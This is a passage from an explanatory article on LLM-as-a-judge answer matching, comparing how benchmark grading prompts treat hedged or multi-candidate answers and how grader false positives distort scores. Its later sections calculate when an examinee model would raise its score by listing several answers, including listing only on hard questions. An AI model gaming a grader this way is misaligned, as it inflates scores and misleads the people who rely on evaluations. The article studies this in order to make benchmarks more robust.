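# Can language-model graders be fooled by responses that mix right and wrong answers?

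## How a language model grades an answer against a reference

Developers and outside testers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Multiple-choice answers are simple to mark. When the model being tested (the examinee) replies in free text, someone has to decide whether its reply (the response) means the same as the stored correct answer (the reference answer). On many benchmarks, a second language model (the grader) now does this. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call the method answer matching and argue that benchmarks should adopt it widely.

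The comparison is easy to picture when a response gives one answer, but an examinee can also write the right answer next to a wrong one. Chandak and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether vague or multiple answers could fool a grader. If such answers do, a published score partly measures how an examinee phrases its guesses.

### From question to score

For example, the question "What is the capital of Spain?" might have the reference answer "Madrid". The examinee receives only the question, with no answer options, and writes a word or a paragraph. Evaluation software then pastes the question, the reference answer and the response into a prompt for the grader. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts each text between markers and asks the grader to reason first and end with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. According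 to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the software reads only the last grade in the grader's output. If the grader repeats a "C" from the examinee's response while reasoning, that "C" therefore does not count.

The grader is in effect a function of three texts:

$$J(\text{question}, \text{reference}, \text{response}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the grader accepts the response} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

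The benchmark's accuracy is the average of $J$ over its $n$ questions, with $q_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ for the question, reference answer and response:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, a_i, r_i)$$

The scoring rules also determine which questions count toward $n$. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer and an empty reply both count as 0, but a question is left out of the average if the software cannot find a grade in the grader's output. In the policy's example, four questions produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one software error and one unreadable grade, and the reported accuracy is 1/2 rather than 1/4. So a response that leaves the grader unable to produce a readable grade lowers the examinee's score less than a wrong answer does.

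The formula does not guarantee that $J$ is correct. $J$ is the output of a particular model with a particular prompt, and testers change both. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader, with the benchmark's official grading prompt and one attempt per question. Until August 2026, the company used the much older GPT-4o to grade Humanity's Last Exam. When it replaced the graders of that test and two others, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on its composite index and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. This is only weak evidence that changing the grader has little effect, because the index averages over many benchmarks, so a single benchmark can move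 further than the index does, and the same update also revised a test unrelated to these graders.

### Why benchmarks moved to this method

The oldest alternative is exact match, which accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference answer after software has standardized capitals and punctuation. It rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about an earlier name of Beijing, where the reference answer was "Peking" and "Jicheng", also correct, was marked wrong. They re-marked twelve systems' answers to 301 questions by hand. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. Adding 64 sample questions with answers to its prompt raised the exact-match score by 21 points, to 33.9%,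 but mostly by changing the format of its answers, since the score by human judgement rose by only about 4 points, to 75.8%.

A looser check asks only whether the response contains the reference answer somewhere, and it solves the problem of full sentences. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used both checks as baselines for their study of model graders, under the names "exact match" and "contains". The looser one still misses paraphrases. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) mentions "6" against "six", and for one trained model it reports 69.1% correct by this check and 88.4% by a model grader. (Some of that gap could also be leniency on the grader's part; the two totals alone cannot separate the causes.)

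"Contains" matching also accepts wrong answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) gives the example of a question about moving quickly on foot, with the reference answer "run" and the response "A bank run". The response is wrong but passes because it contains the reference string. Worse, the check accepts any list that includes the reference answer, however long. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) include a checklist for benchmark builders that requires a substring check to handle negations such as "not" and to prevent an examinee from passing by listing every possible answer.

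Multiple choice avoids all this because the examinee must pick one option and the software only compares letters, but the options themselves can give away much of the answer to a model trained to look for it. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options for most questions, where guessing would give about 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options, it reached 83%. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show that every examinee exploits the options. But when they removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by over 20% across the models they tested.

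Free-text answers have drawbacks too. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following..."), and Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions to keep those with a single answer that a reader could work out from the question alone. Free text also lets an examinee give two answers at once. Exact match and single-option multiple choice don't award a point for that, but a model grader might, because the grade depends on how the model interprets the response.

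Some researchers combine exact match with a model grader. In the search tasks of *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), the grader receives only answers that failed exact match. This saves money and still gives credit for correct paraphrases. But the grader then judges mostly difficult cases, so its error rate on these answers may be well above its error rate on a whole benchmark.

### Judging without a reference, and choosing between two responses

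People often use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for two different grading tasks. A judge without a reference answer must work out for itself whether the response is correct, while a judge with one only has to decide whether the response is equivalent to the reference, given the question. Chandak and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 both tasks on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They measured the model's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

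A reference does not always make grading easier. If the task is to produce a graph that contains a cycle, checking for the cycle is simple, but deciding whether the graph is equivalent to the reference graph can be very hard. References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

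In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two responses to the same task and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis uses this method for long pieces of professional work, where no single correct answer exists, and turns the preferences into ratings like those of chess players. The comparison only ranks the responses, so one can win even when both are wrong, and the judge doesn't decide whether a two-part answer deserves the point.

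### False positives and false negatives

A grader can make two kinds of mistakes. Accepting "Barcelona" as the capital of Spain is a false positive, and rejecting "the city of Madrid" is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader marks right, and the false negative rate is the share of right responses that it marks wrong.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, supplies real numbers. Human markers and a model grader both marked GPT-4o's answers. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the people accepted 720, of which the grader rejected 108, and they rejected 280, of which the grader accepted 9. The false negative rate is thus 108/720, or 15%, and the false positive rate 9/280, or about 3.2%. (The paper itself gives 10.8% and 0.9%, because it divides by all answers.) With $p$ for the true accuracy and FNR and FPR for the two rates,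 the published score comes out as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{FNR})\,p + \text{FPR}\,(1 - p),$$

which here is $0.85 \times 0.72 + 0.032 \times 0.28$, or 62.1%. The grader cost GPT-4o ten points, partly because it rejected answers that were consistent with the reference but less specific.

How closely graders agree with people varies with the model and the task. A grader with a very low false positive rate can still often accept responses that list several answers or contradict themselves, because the rate is an average over the wrong answers the examinees happened to give. If nearly all of those answers name only one wrong city, a grader can reject almost all of them and still accept most responses that name both Madrid and Barcelona.

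### Binary and continuous scoring

The function $J$ above allows only yes or no, which is binary scoring. Under continuous scoring, the grader returns a number from 0 to 1. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) wrote nearly identical prompts for the two. In both, they describe the grader as strict and instruct it to compare content with the reference answer instead of assessing correctness itself. The binary prompt requires a 1 or a 0, while the continuous prompt requires a value in tenths, with values between 0 and 1 indicating partial alignment. Inspect has a coarser version of continuous scoring, with an optional partial grade that counts as 0.5 by default.

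The choice between binary and continuous scoring matters when a response partly matches the reference and partly conflicts with it. A binary grader must mark the response correct or incorrect, while a continuous grader can give "Madrid or Barcelona" a 0.5, which counts toward the benchmark's average even though the examinee never settled on an answer.

Other benchmarks use named grades instead of numbers. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, has three: correct, incorrect and not attempted. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth, partial answer, but only fully correct answers count towards accuracy.

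### Seven responses to one question

The table shows seven ways to answer the question about Spain and the results of the two string checks for each. A mixed answer contains the reference answer and at least one answer incompatible with it.

| Kind of response | Example | Exact match | "Contains" | Mixed answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answer | Madrid. | accept | accept | no |
| Hedged single answer | Probably Madrid, but I am not sure. | reject | accept | no |
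| List with the right answer in it | It could be Madrid, Barcelona or Seville. | reject | accept | yes |
| Two contradictory claims as equals | The capital of Spain is Madrid. The capital of Spain is Barcelona. | reject | accept | yes |
| Right answer, later withdrawn | It is Madrid. No, that is wrong: it is Barcelona. | reject | accept | yes |
| Long but correct answer | Spain's capital is Madrid. Barcelona is the capital of Catalonia, not of the country. | reject | accept | no |
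| No answer | I would have to look that up. | reject | reject | no |

Exact match accepts one of the seven and "contains" accepts six. Neither method distinguishes the long correct answer, which mentions Barcelona only to comment on another city, from the list, which offers Barcelona as a possible answer. A benchmark needs a grader that can read the response to make that distinction.

A response can be hedged, mixed, or both. The list is both. The hedged single answer is not mixed, because it gives only one candidate, and the two flat contradictory claims are mixed but not hedged. The withdrawn answer differs from the other mixed answers because it has a final answer, Barcelona. If the order of the cities were reversed, the response would still be mixed, but its final answer would be Madrid.

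Some questions call for several names. In an example from Thakur and colleagues, the reference answer lists the five Tudor monarchs, leaving out Lady Jane Grey, and a response becomes mixed only when it adds a sixth name, such as James I. Sometimes the reference is incomplete. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports a question about the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015. A response with both years is right and not mixed, but a grader cannot tell that from a reference that gives only one of them.

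Plain accuracy gives a reply with no answer the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing. SimpleQA also reports the share correct among attempted questions, which can rank models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1%. GPT-4o scored higher on all questions, 38.2% to 28.9%, but Claude scored higher on attempted questions, 44.5% to 38.0%.

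The grader's instructions determine whether the three mixed answers in the table deserve credit. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes two ready-made model graders in Inspect. One assesses whether the output is a correct answer, and the other assesses whether it contains a given fact. All three mixed answers would pass the second grader if it followed its instructions literally.

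## What grading instructions say about several answers

A response fools a grader only if the grader breaks its instructions by accepting it. Benchmarks differ on whether an answer like "Madrid or Barcelona" should get a point. The rules are in each benchmark's grading prompt, and many of these prompts are public.

### SimpleQA allows doubt but not a second candidate

Wei and colleagues define SimpleQA's three grades by whether a response fully contains the reference answer and whether anything in the response contradicts it. A response that fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it is correct. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect, even if the contradiction is hedged. A response that neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it is "not attempted".

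In the prompt, Wei and colleagues explicitly permit hedging and guessing, provided that the response includes the whole reference answer and no incorrect information. Much of the prompt consists of examples about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. A response that gives both names but adds that the examinee is unsure and would have to double-check counts as correct. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" counts as incorrect, as does a response that offers three alternative pairs of names, even though the first pair is Malia and Sasha. In another example, a response correctly names Wout Weghorst as the Dutch player who scored against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, but it counts as incorrect because it adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk scored too.

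Under these rules a hedged single answer can earn the point, while a mixed answer can't, however carefully the examinee words it.

The examples don't fit the definitions perfectly. The prompt lists "Malia." as an incorrect response, although it contradicts nothing and should therefore be "not attempted". A response that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child's name is "not attempted". Perhaps the difference is that "Malia" alone implies that Obama has only one child, but the prompt doesn't include this explanation.

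A vague number raises the same problem, because it covers many possible answers at once. If the reference is 120k, "more than 50k" counts as "not attempted", since it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

Several later benchmarks borrowed the SimpleQA rules and changed them slightly:

- In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a contradiction makes the response incorrect even if the examinee resolves it. "It is Barcelona. No, that is wrong: it is Madrid" gets no credit.
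- Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEALQA*, copied most of the prompt for questions on which web searches return conflicting results, and added a rule against internal inconsistency. If the correct count of basketball players is 8, a response that states 8 but lists 7 or 9 names is incorrect.
- The version in *Cortex* (2026) is only a few lines long and has no examples. A false addition makes a response incorrect, and a response too vague to make a factual claim is "not attempted". "Madrid or Barcelona" could fall under either grade, though it gets no point in either case.

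### SimpleQA Verified requires commitment

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised both the questions and the grading prompt. To find weaknesses in the old prompt, they collected responses from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times, at a setting that makes its output highly random. They read the responses whose grades varied most, which included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, and soft refusals or hedges. This suggests that the old prompt didn't make clear how to grade such cases, although the random setting makes grades vary more than they would in ordinary use.

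Under the new prompt, a response may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one as the more likely answer. The grader then judges only that candidate. If the response never commits, the grade is "not attempted". Haas and colleagues moved the example with three pairs of names from the incorrect list to the "not attempted" list. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" stayed incorrect, which makes sense because the response asserts that Susan is a third daughter rather than offering her as an alternative.

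They wanted to make sure that an examinee gains nothing by running through possible guesses, one of which may be right. But the old prompt already gave such a list no credit, and the new grade is milder. The difference matters because both benchmarks combine two percentages into one score, the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. With $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $n$ unattempted questions, their harmonic mean is

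$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

Suppose an examinee answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and answers the other 10 with lists that include the right answer but don't commit to it. Under the old rule the lists count as incorrect, so $F = 80/200$, or 40%. Under the new rule they count as unattempted, so $F = 80/190$, or 42.1%. If a lenient grader accepted all ten lists, $F$ would be 50%. The new rule therefore raises the score slightly, but by much less than full credit for the lists would.

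The gap between the two rules can be much larger with other scores. Wei and colleagues also propose a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and $-p$ for an incorrect one. With $p = 9$, the examinee loses 90 points for the ten lists under the old rule and none under the new one.

The bigger change is for responses that commit to an answer. "It is Barcelona. No, that is wrong: it is Madrid" is correct under the new rule because the final answer is Madrid. Haas and colleagues also tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. In one of their examples, the examinee names the right governor of Assam for a period in 1949 and adds the dates of his term. A wrong date would not affect the grade under the new prompt, but under the short rule in *Cortex* it would be a false claim and make the whole response incorrect.

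It is hard to tell how much the new wording changed published scores. Haas and colleagues used the same grader for the old and new question sets, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Their "hedged" column ranges from 0.7% of responses for OpenAI's o3 to 66.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, but it covers everything the examinee did not attempt, including plain refusals, so it doesn't show how many responses listed several answers.

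The instructions to the examinee matter too. For *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI uses Google's grading prompt but tells the examinee that there is no penalty for a wrong answer and that it should give its single best guess. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, so a list of answers that doesn't commit to one counts the same as a wrong answer.

### Humanity's Last Exam extracts a final answer first

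In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) require the examinee to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, each under its own label. The grader first copies out the final exact answer, or writes "None" if there isn't one. It then explains whether that answer differs meaningfully from the reference, without trying to solve the problem. It ends with a verdict of yes or no, which must be no if there is any inconsistency, ambiguity or lack of equivalence.

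Grading only the final answer protects examinees that reason at length. An explanation can consider Barcelona and Seville and reject both, and the response still passes if its final answer is "Madrid". If the final answer is "Madrid or Barcelona", the grader can write "None" or copy the whole phrase and find it ambiguous, and in both cases it marks the response incorrect.

The prompt contains no instruction on which answer to extract when a response gives several, and the grader already has the reference answer when it makes that choice. It could wrongly extract "Madrid" from "Madrid or Barcelona" and then correctly match it to the reference "Madrid". Extracting the answer in a separate step, without access to the reference, would prevent the grader from choosing an answer because it matches, though it could still choose badly.

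Scale AI, which built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, calls the test's grader both an extractor and a judge. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the company warns that other grading models and prompts can lead to small differences in borderline cases. Its example concerns how precise a number must be and doesn't address how to grade a response with several answers.

For questions with lettered options, the grader in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) extracts the final answer and checks whether its letters exactly match the reference letters. If the correct options are A and C, both "A" and "A, C, D" fail. A refusal, or a claim that nobody can determine the answer, also counts as incorrect.

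### FrontierScience-Olympiad checks only equivalence

Other prompts don't mention several answers. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a set of science problems from OpenAI in the style of international olympiads. Its prompt gives the grader the attempted answer and the reference answer and tells it to compare the two numbers, expressions or phrases.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces the grading prompt. The prompt has instructions on units, rounding and alternative names for chemical compounds, and requires the grader to reply YES or NO. It has no instructions on lists or hedges, or on how to find the final answer in a longer text. It also omits the question, which a grader might need to tell a rival answer from a harmless addition.

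On a strict reading, "6.7 or 9.1" is not equivalent to "6.7", so the grader should reply NO. But a YES would break no explicit rule about multiple answers, so a tester could call it a mistake only by relying on the word "equivalent". Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by writing questions with a single short answer, but the answer to one of their sample chemistry problems consists of five compounds. A response with four correct compounds and one wrong one would presumably fail as a whole.

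The grading of a separate set of research problems deliberately allows some mistakes. The grader awards up to ten points for specific parts of the work, and seven or more count as success.

### DeepSearchQA grades sets of answers

Many useful questions have a list as their answer, so whoever answers must decide where to stop. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 900 research tasks for models that search the web. Some tasks have a single answer and others a set of answers. The benchmark sorts every response into one of four categories, using $S$ for the set of submitted answers and $G$ for the set of correct answers. The question "Which countries make up the Benelux?", whose answer is Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, can illustrate all four.

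| Category | Sets | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | $S = G$ | Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg |
| Fully incorrect | $S \cap G = \emptyset$ | France, Germany |
| Partially correct | $\emptyset \neq S \cap G \subsetneq G$ | Belgium, Luxembourg, France |
| Correct with extraneous answers | $G \subsetneq S$ | Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany |

Only the first category counts as a success under the strict rule. Gupta and colleagues also report three continuous measures. Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct, recall is the share of correct items that the examinee submitted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

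$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The last response in the table contains five countries, including all three correct ones. Its precision is $3/5 = 0.6$, its recall is $3/3 = 1$, and its F1 is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. A shorter response with only Belgium and Luxembourg has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. So leaving out one country lowers F1 slightly less here than adding two wrong ones. Neither response gets any credit under the strict rule.

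(This F1 describes one response. The score $F$ for SimpleQA has the same name in the papers, but it describes a whole benchmark.)

The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each reference item as present or absent and lists any excess items. It doesn't have to decide whether a mixed answer deserves the point, so it has less room for leniency than with a yes-or-no prompt. It must still decide whether the examinee offered an item, such as France, as an answer or only mentioned it.

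For single-answer questions, Gupta and colleagues treat extra candidate answers as a failure, with examples such as "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia. They describe F1 on such questions as either 1 or 0, but their formula gives "Canberra or Sydney" an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1. Anyone who reproduces the benchmark has to choose between the description and the formula.

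The results below show how often systems find every correct item but also add extra ones. The fourth column is the share of complete answers that contained extra items, calculated from the two columns before it.

| System | Fully correct (%) | Correct with extras (%) | Extras among complete answers (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2 | 8.1 | 11 | 79.0 |
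| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4 | 6.6 | 10 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 15 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 21 | 66.5 |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40.4 | 7.8 | 16 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 5.9 | 19 | 43.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0 | 4.2 | 15 | 40.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 2.9 | 15 | 27.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 | 1.9 | 13 | 22.2 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest share of answers with extras, mostly because it rarely found all the correct items. Among complete answers, it included extras about as often as the leading system. A low number in the third column is therefore poor evidence that a system avoids adding extras.

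The scoring rule can also change the ranking. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Pro Preview on fully correct answers, 59.4% to 56.6%, but trails it on F1. If complete answers with extra items counted as correct, the two would nearly tie, at 66.0% and 66.5%, and the Gemini Deep Research Agent would rise ten points to 76.4%.

The extra answers that Gupta and colleagues call a hedging failure probably include some hedges, but they also include ordinary mistakes. One of their examples is a list of planets that includes Pluto, which could come from a system that confidently classes Pluto as a planet. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so these percentages can't distinguish deliberate hedges from mistakes.

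### One question under every rule

The next table applies the rules, as written, to two mixed answers about the capital of Spain. Only the second commits to one city. For the rule on option letters, each city counts as a lettered option.

| Rule | "Madrid or Barcelona." | "Madrid or Barcelona, but most likely Madrid." |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | incorrect | incorrect |
| Chinese SimpleQA | incorrect | incorrect |
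| SealQA | incorrect | incorrect |
| Shortened SimpleQA rule | incorrect or not attempted | unclear |
| SimpleQA Verified | not attempted | correct |
| Humanity's Last Exam | no | yes, if the grader extracts "Madrid" |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | no explicit rule; strictly, no | no explicit rule |
| Exactly matching option letters | incorrect | correct, if the grader extracts one letter |
| DeepSearchQA, strict | no credit | no credit, if Barcelona counts as submitted |
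| DeepSearchQA, F1 | 0 as described, 0.67 by formula | the same, if Barcelona counts as submitted |
| Inspect's check for a given fact | accept | accept |

The second response gets no point on SimpleQA and a full point on SimpleQA Verified, though both graders have followed their instructions correctly. A model that habitually answers this way would score lower on SimpleQA than on SimpleQA Verified, even with the same knowledge. Someone who saw only the scores might attribute the difference to the questions.

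The first response, "Madrid or Barcelona", does worse. None of the benchmark rules clearly gives it full credit; only Inspect's general-purpose check for a fact does. A grader that accepts it on one of these benchmarks is usually departing from its instructions. The prompts define what counts as a mistake, though the equivalence prompt barely does, and experiments are needed to measure how often graders make one.

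### Honest doubt or a single answer?

A response that admits doubt arguably deserves some credit. Someone who asks for the capital of Spain and hears "Madrid or Barcelona" has learned something and knows to check. "Seville" is worse, because it is wrong and sounds certain. A benchmark that gives both responses zero doesn't reflect this difference, and it rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal examinee as one that gets as many questions right as possible and skips those it isn't confident about.

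QCRI's version of *SimpleQA* goes further than most in this direction, reporting the percentage of responses that are either factually correct or properly acknowledge uncertainty. This rewards honesty, but a model could score 100% by answering "I don't know" to every question. The score is hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge unless the share of correct answers appears next to it.

One reason to require the examinee to commit to a single answer is that the question has only one, and finding it is the examinee's job. Someone who receives "Canberra or Sydney" still has to find out which is right, and may have known those two names already. If lists earned full credit, an examinee could also raise its accuracy by making them longer, and nobody could tell from the score whether it knew more or had only listed more candidates.

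The case for requiring models to commit to one answer seems stronger for single-answer questions, mainly because a benchmark can measure doubt separately. SimpleQA accepts "Madrid, but I'm not sure", so models don't have to feign certainty. Humanity's Last Exam has a separate line for confidence, so readers can check whether, for instance, answers given with 50% confidence are right about half the time. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70% for all eight models in their first results, so those models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. By August 2025, the lowest calibration error on Scale AI's leaderboard was 34%, for a model that answered about 20% of the questions correctly.

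## When listing several answers would raise a benchmark score

Most benchmark rules give an answer like "Madrid or Barcelona" no credit, but a grader can give it credit anyway. Whether an examinee would gain from such answers depends on how often the grader makes this mistake and how well the examinee would score with single guesses. The calculations below are illustrative, and their inputs are assumptions unless a source is cited.

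### What grader errors do to a score

The formula that accounted for GPT-4o's ten lost points on the statute questions works for any benchmark. With $a$ for the true accuracy under the benchmark's rules and $s$ for the observed score, it is

$$s = a\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - a)\,\text{FPR}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. It also applies to a medical screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones.

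False positives add $(1-a)\,\text{FPR}$ to the score and false negatives subtract $a\,\text{FNR}$. Only wrong responses can become false positives, so false positives raise the scores of weak examinees most. The table assumes a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%.

| True accuracy | Added by false positives | Lost to false negatives | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 points | 0.6 points | 23.4% |
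| 50% | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 51.0% |
| 75% | 1.25 points | 2.25 points | 74.0% |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 2.7 points | 87.8% |

The two errors cancel when $a = \text{FPR}/(\text{FPR} + \text{FNR})$, which is 62.5% here. The grader overstates accuracy below that threshold and understates it above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold and illustrates it with a much worse grader, whose FPR of 30% and FNR of 10% put the threshold at 75%. For the grader of the statute questions, with an FPR of 3.2% and an FNR of 15%, the threshold is about 18%, so that grader would understate the accuracy of almost any good model.

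Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen enough that false negatives can outweigh false positives. Claude Fable 5.2, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2% with tools, against 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the results table in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. If the grader accepted 5% of wrong responses and never rejected a right one, Fable's true accuracy would be 72.8%, 1.4 points below its published score. If the grader also rejected 3% of right responses, Fable's true accuracy would be 75.2%, a point above the published score. For a model with an observed score of 20%, a grader that accepted 5% of wrong responses and rejected no right ones would imply a true accuracy of only 15.8%, so more than a fifth of the score would be grader error.

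A grader's occasional leniency towards ordinary wrong answers can't explain much of a score like 74.2%, but frequent leniency towards lists could explain more. If the tested model listed candidates whenever it was stuck, and the grader therefore accepted 25% of its wrong responses, 74.2% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 68%. This example is hypothetical because the published score doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 gives several answers.

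### The break-even point for a list

Suppose that the examinee's favourite answer to a question is right with probability $p$, and that its three favourites include the right answer with probability $c$. The grader accepts a clean right answer with probability $g$, a wholly wrong response with probability $f$, and a mixed answer with probability $m$. The expected scores are

$$\text{one answer: } p\,g + (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{list of three: } c\,m + (1-c)\,f.$$

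The list is better when $m$ exceeds

$$m^* = \frac{p}{c}\,g + \left(1 - \frac{p}{c}\right) f.$$

The ratio $p/c$ is the chance that the favourite is the right answer, given that the right answer is in the list. If the grader handles simple responses well, $g$ is close to 1 and $f$ is close to 0, so $m^*$ is close to $p/c$.

Suppose an examinee's single answer is right with probability $p = 0.40$, and a list of its answers includes the right one with probability $c = 0.65$. Suppose also that the grader accepts a right single answer with probability $g = 0.97$ and an entirely wrong response with probability $f = 0.02$. The expected score is then $0.388 + 0.012 = 0.400$ for a single answer and $0.65m + 0.007$ for a list, where $m$ is the share of mixed answers the grader accepts. The two are equal when $m$ is about 0.60. If the grader accepted 80% of mixed answers, listing would raise the score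 from 40.0% to 52.7%, although the examinee knew nothing more. If it accepted none, the score would fall to 0.7%.

The break-even $m$ is lower for harder questions, because a single guess is usually wrong. With $p = 0.15$ and $c = 0.45$, one answer has an expected score of 0.1625 and the list has an expected score of $0.45m + 0.011$, so the break-even $m$ is about 0.34. Even if the grader correctly rejected three out of five mixed answers, a list would still score higher on average than a single answer on such a question.

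In the extreme case, an examinee knows only that the answer is one of ten equally likely candidates. Then $p = 0.1$ and $c = 1$ if it lists all ten, and listing raises its expected score once the grader accepts more than about 12% of such lists. Each extra candidate raises $c$ but may lower $m$, since a real grader would probably accept a list of ten less often than a list of two. If the top two candidates include the right answer 55% of the time and the top three 65%, adding a third candidate helps only if the grader accepts lists of three at least about 85% as often as lists of two.

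### Listing only when unsure

An examinee can list several answers on some questions and commit to one on others. Suppose half of a benchmark is the hard questions above and half is easier ones with $p = 0.65$ and $c = 0.85$. The benchmark averages are again $p = 0.40$ and $c = 0.65$, so always listing still breaks even at $m = 0.60$. But the break-even is 0.34 on the hard half and 0.75 on the easier half. When $m$ is between those two values, the best policy is to list on the hard questions and commit on the easier ones.

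| Grader accepts mixed answers at | Always one answer | Always a list | List on hard questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.0% | 20.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.7 | 40.0% | 46.2% | 48.2% |
| 0.9 | 40.0% | 59.2% | 52.7% |

At 0.5, always listing lowers the examinee's score by almost seven points, while selective listing raises it by almost four. The difference comes from the easier questions, where listing risks a point that the examinee would probably have earned. So a tester who finds that listing on every question lowers a model's score hasn't shown that listing never raises it.

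To list answers selectively, a model must know which questions are hard for it. The large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam don't show that models lack this knowledge, because calibration error measures whether the stated percentages are right. A model that claims 95% confidence on easy questions and 85% on hard ones is badly overconfident on the hard ones, but it can still tell which questions are harder.

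### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

Lists are a special case of a broader problem with binary scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if "I don't know" always scores 0, it is never the best response for maximizing expected score, because any guess that might be right has an expected score above 0. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". Language models do some or all of the grading on four of the ten, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders may occasionally mark a wrong guess as correct.

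Their argument is about guessing versus abstaining, but it also applies to lists. The examinee's expected score depends on the probability that the grader accepts its response. If the grader is more likely to accept a list than any single answer, the examinee does best by giving a list.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A response that the grader accepts with probability $q$ then has the expected score

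$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

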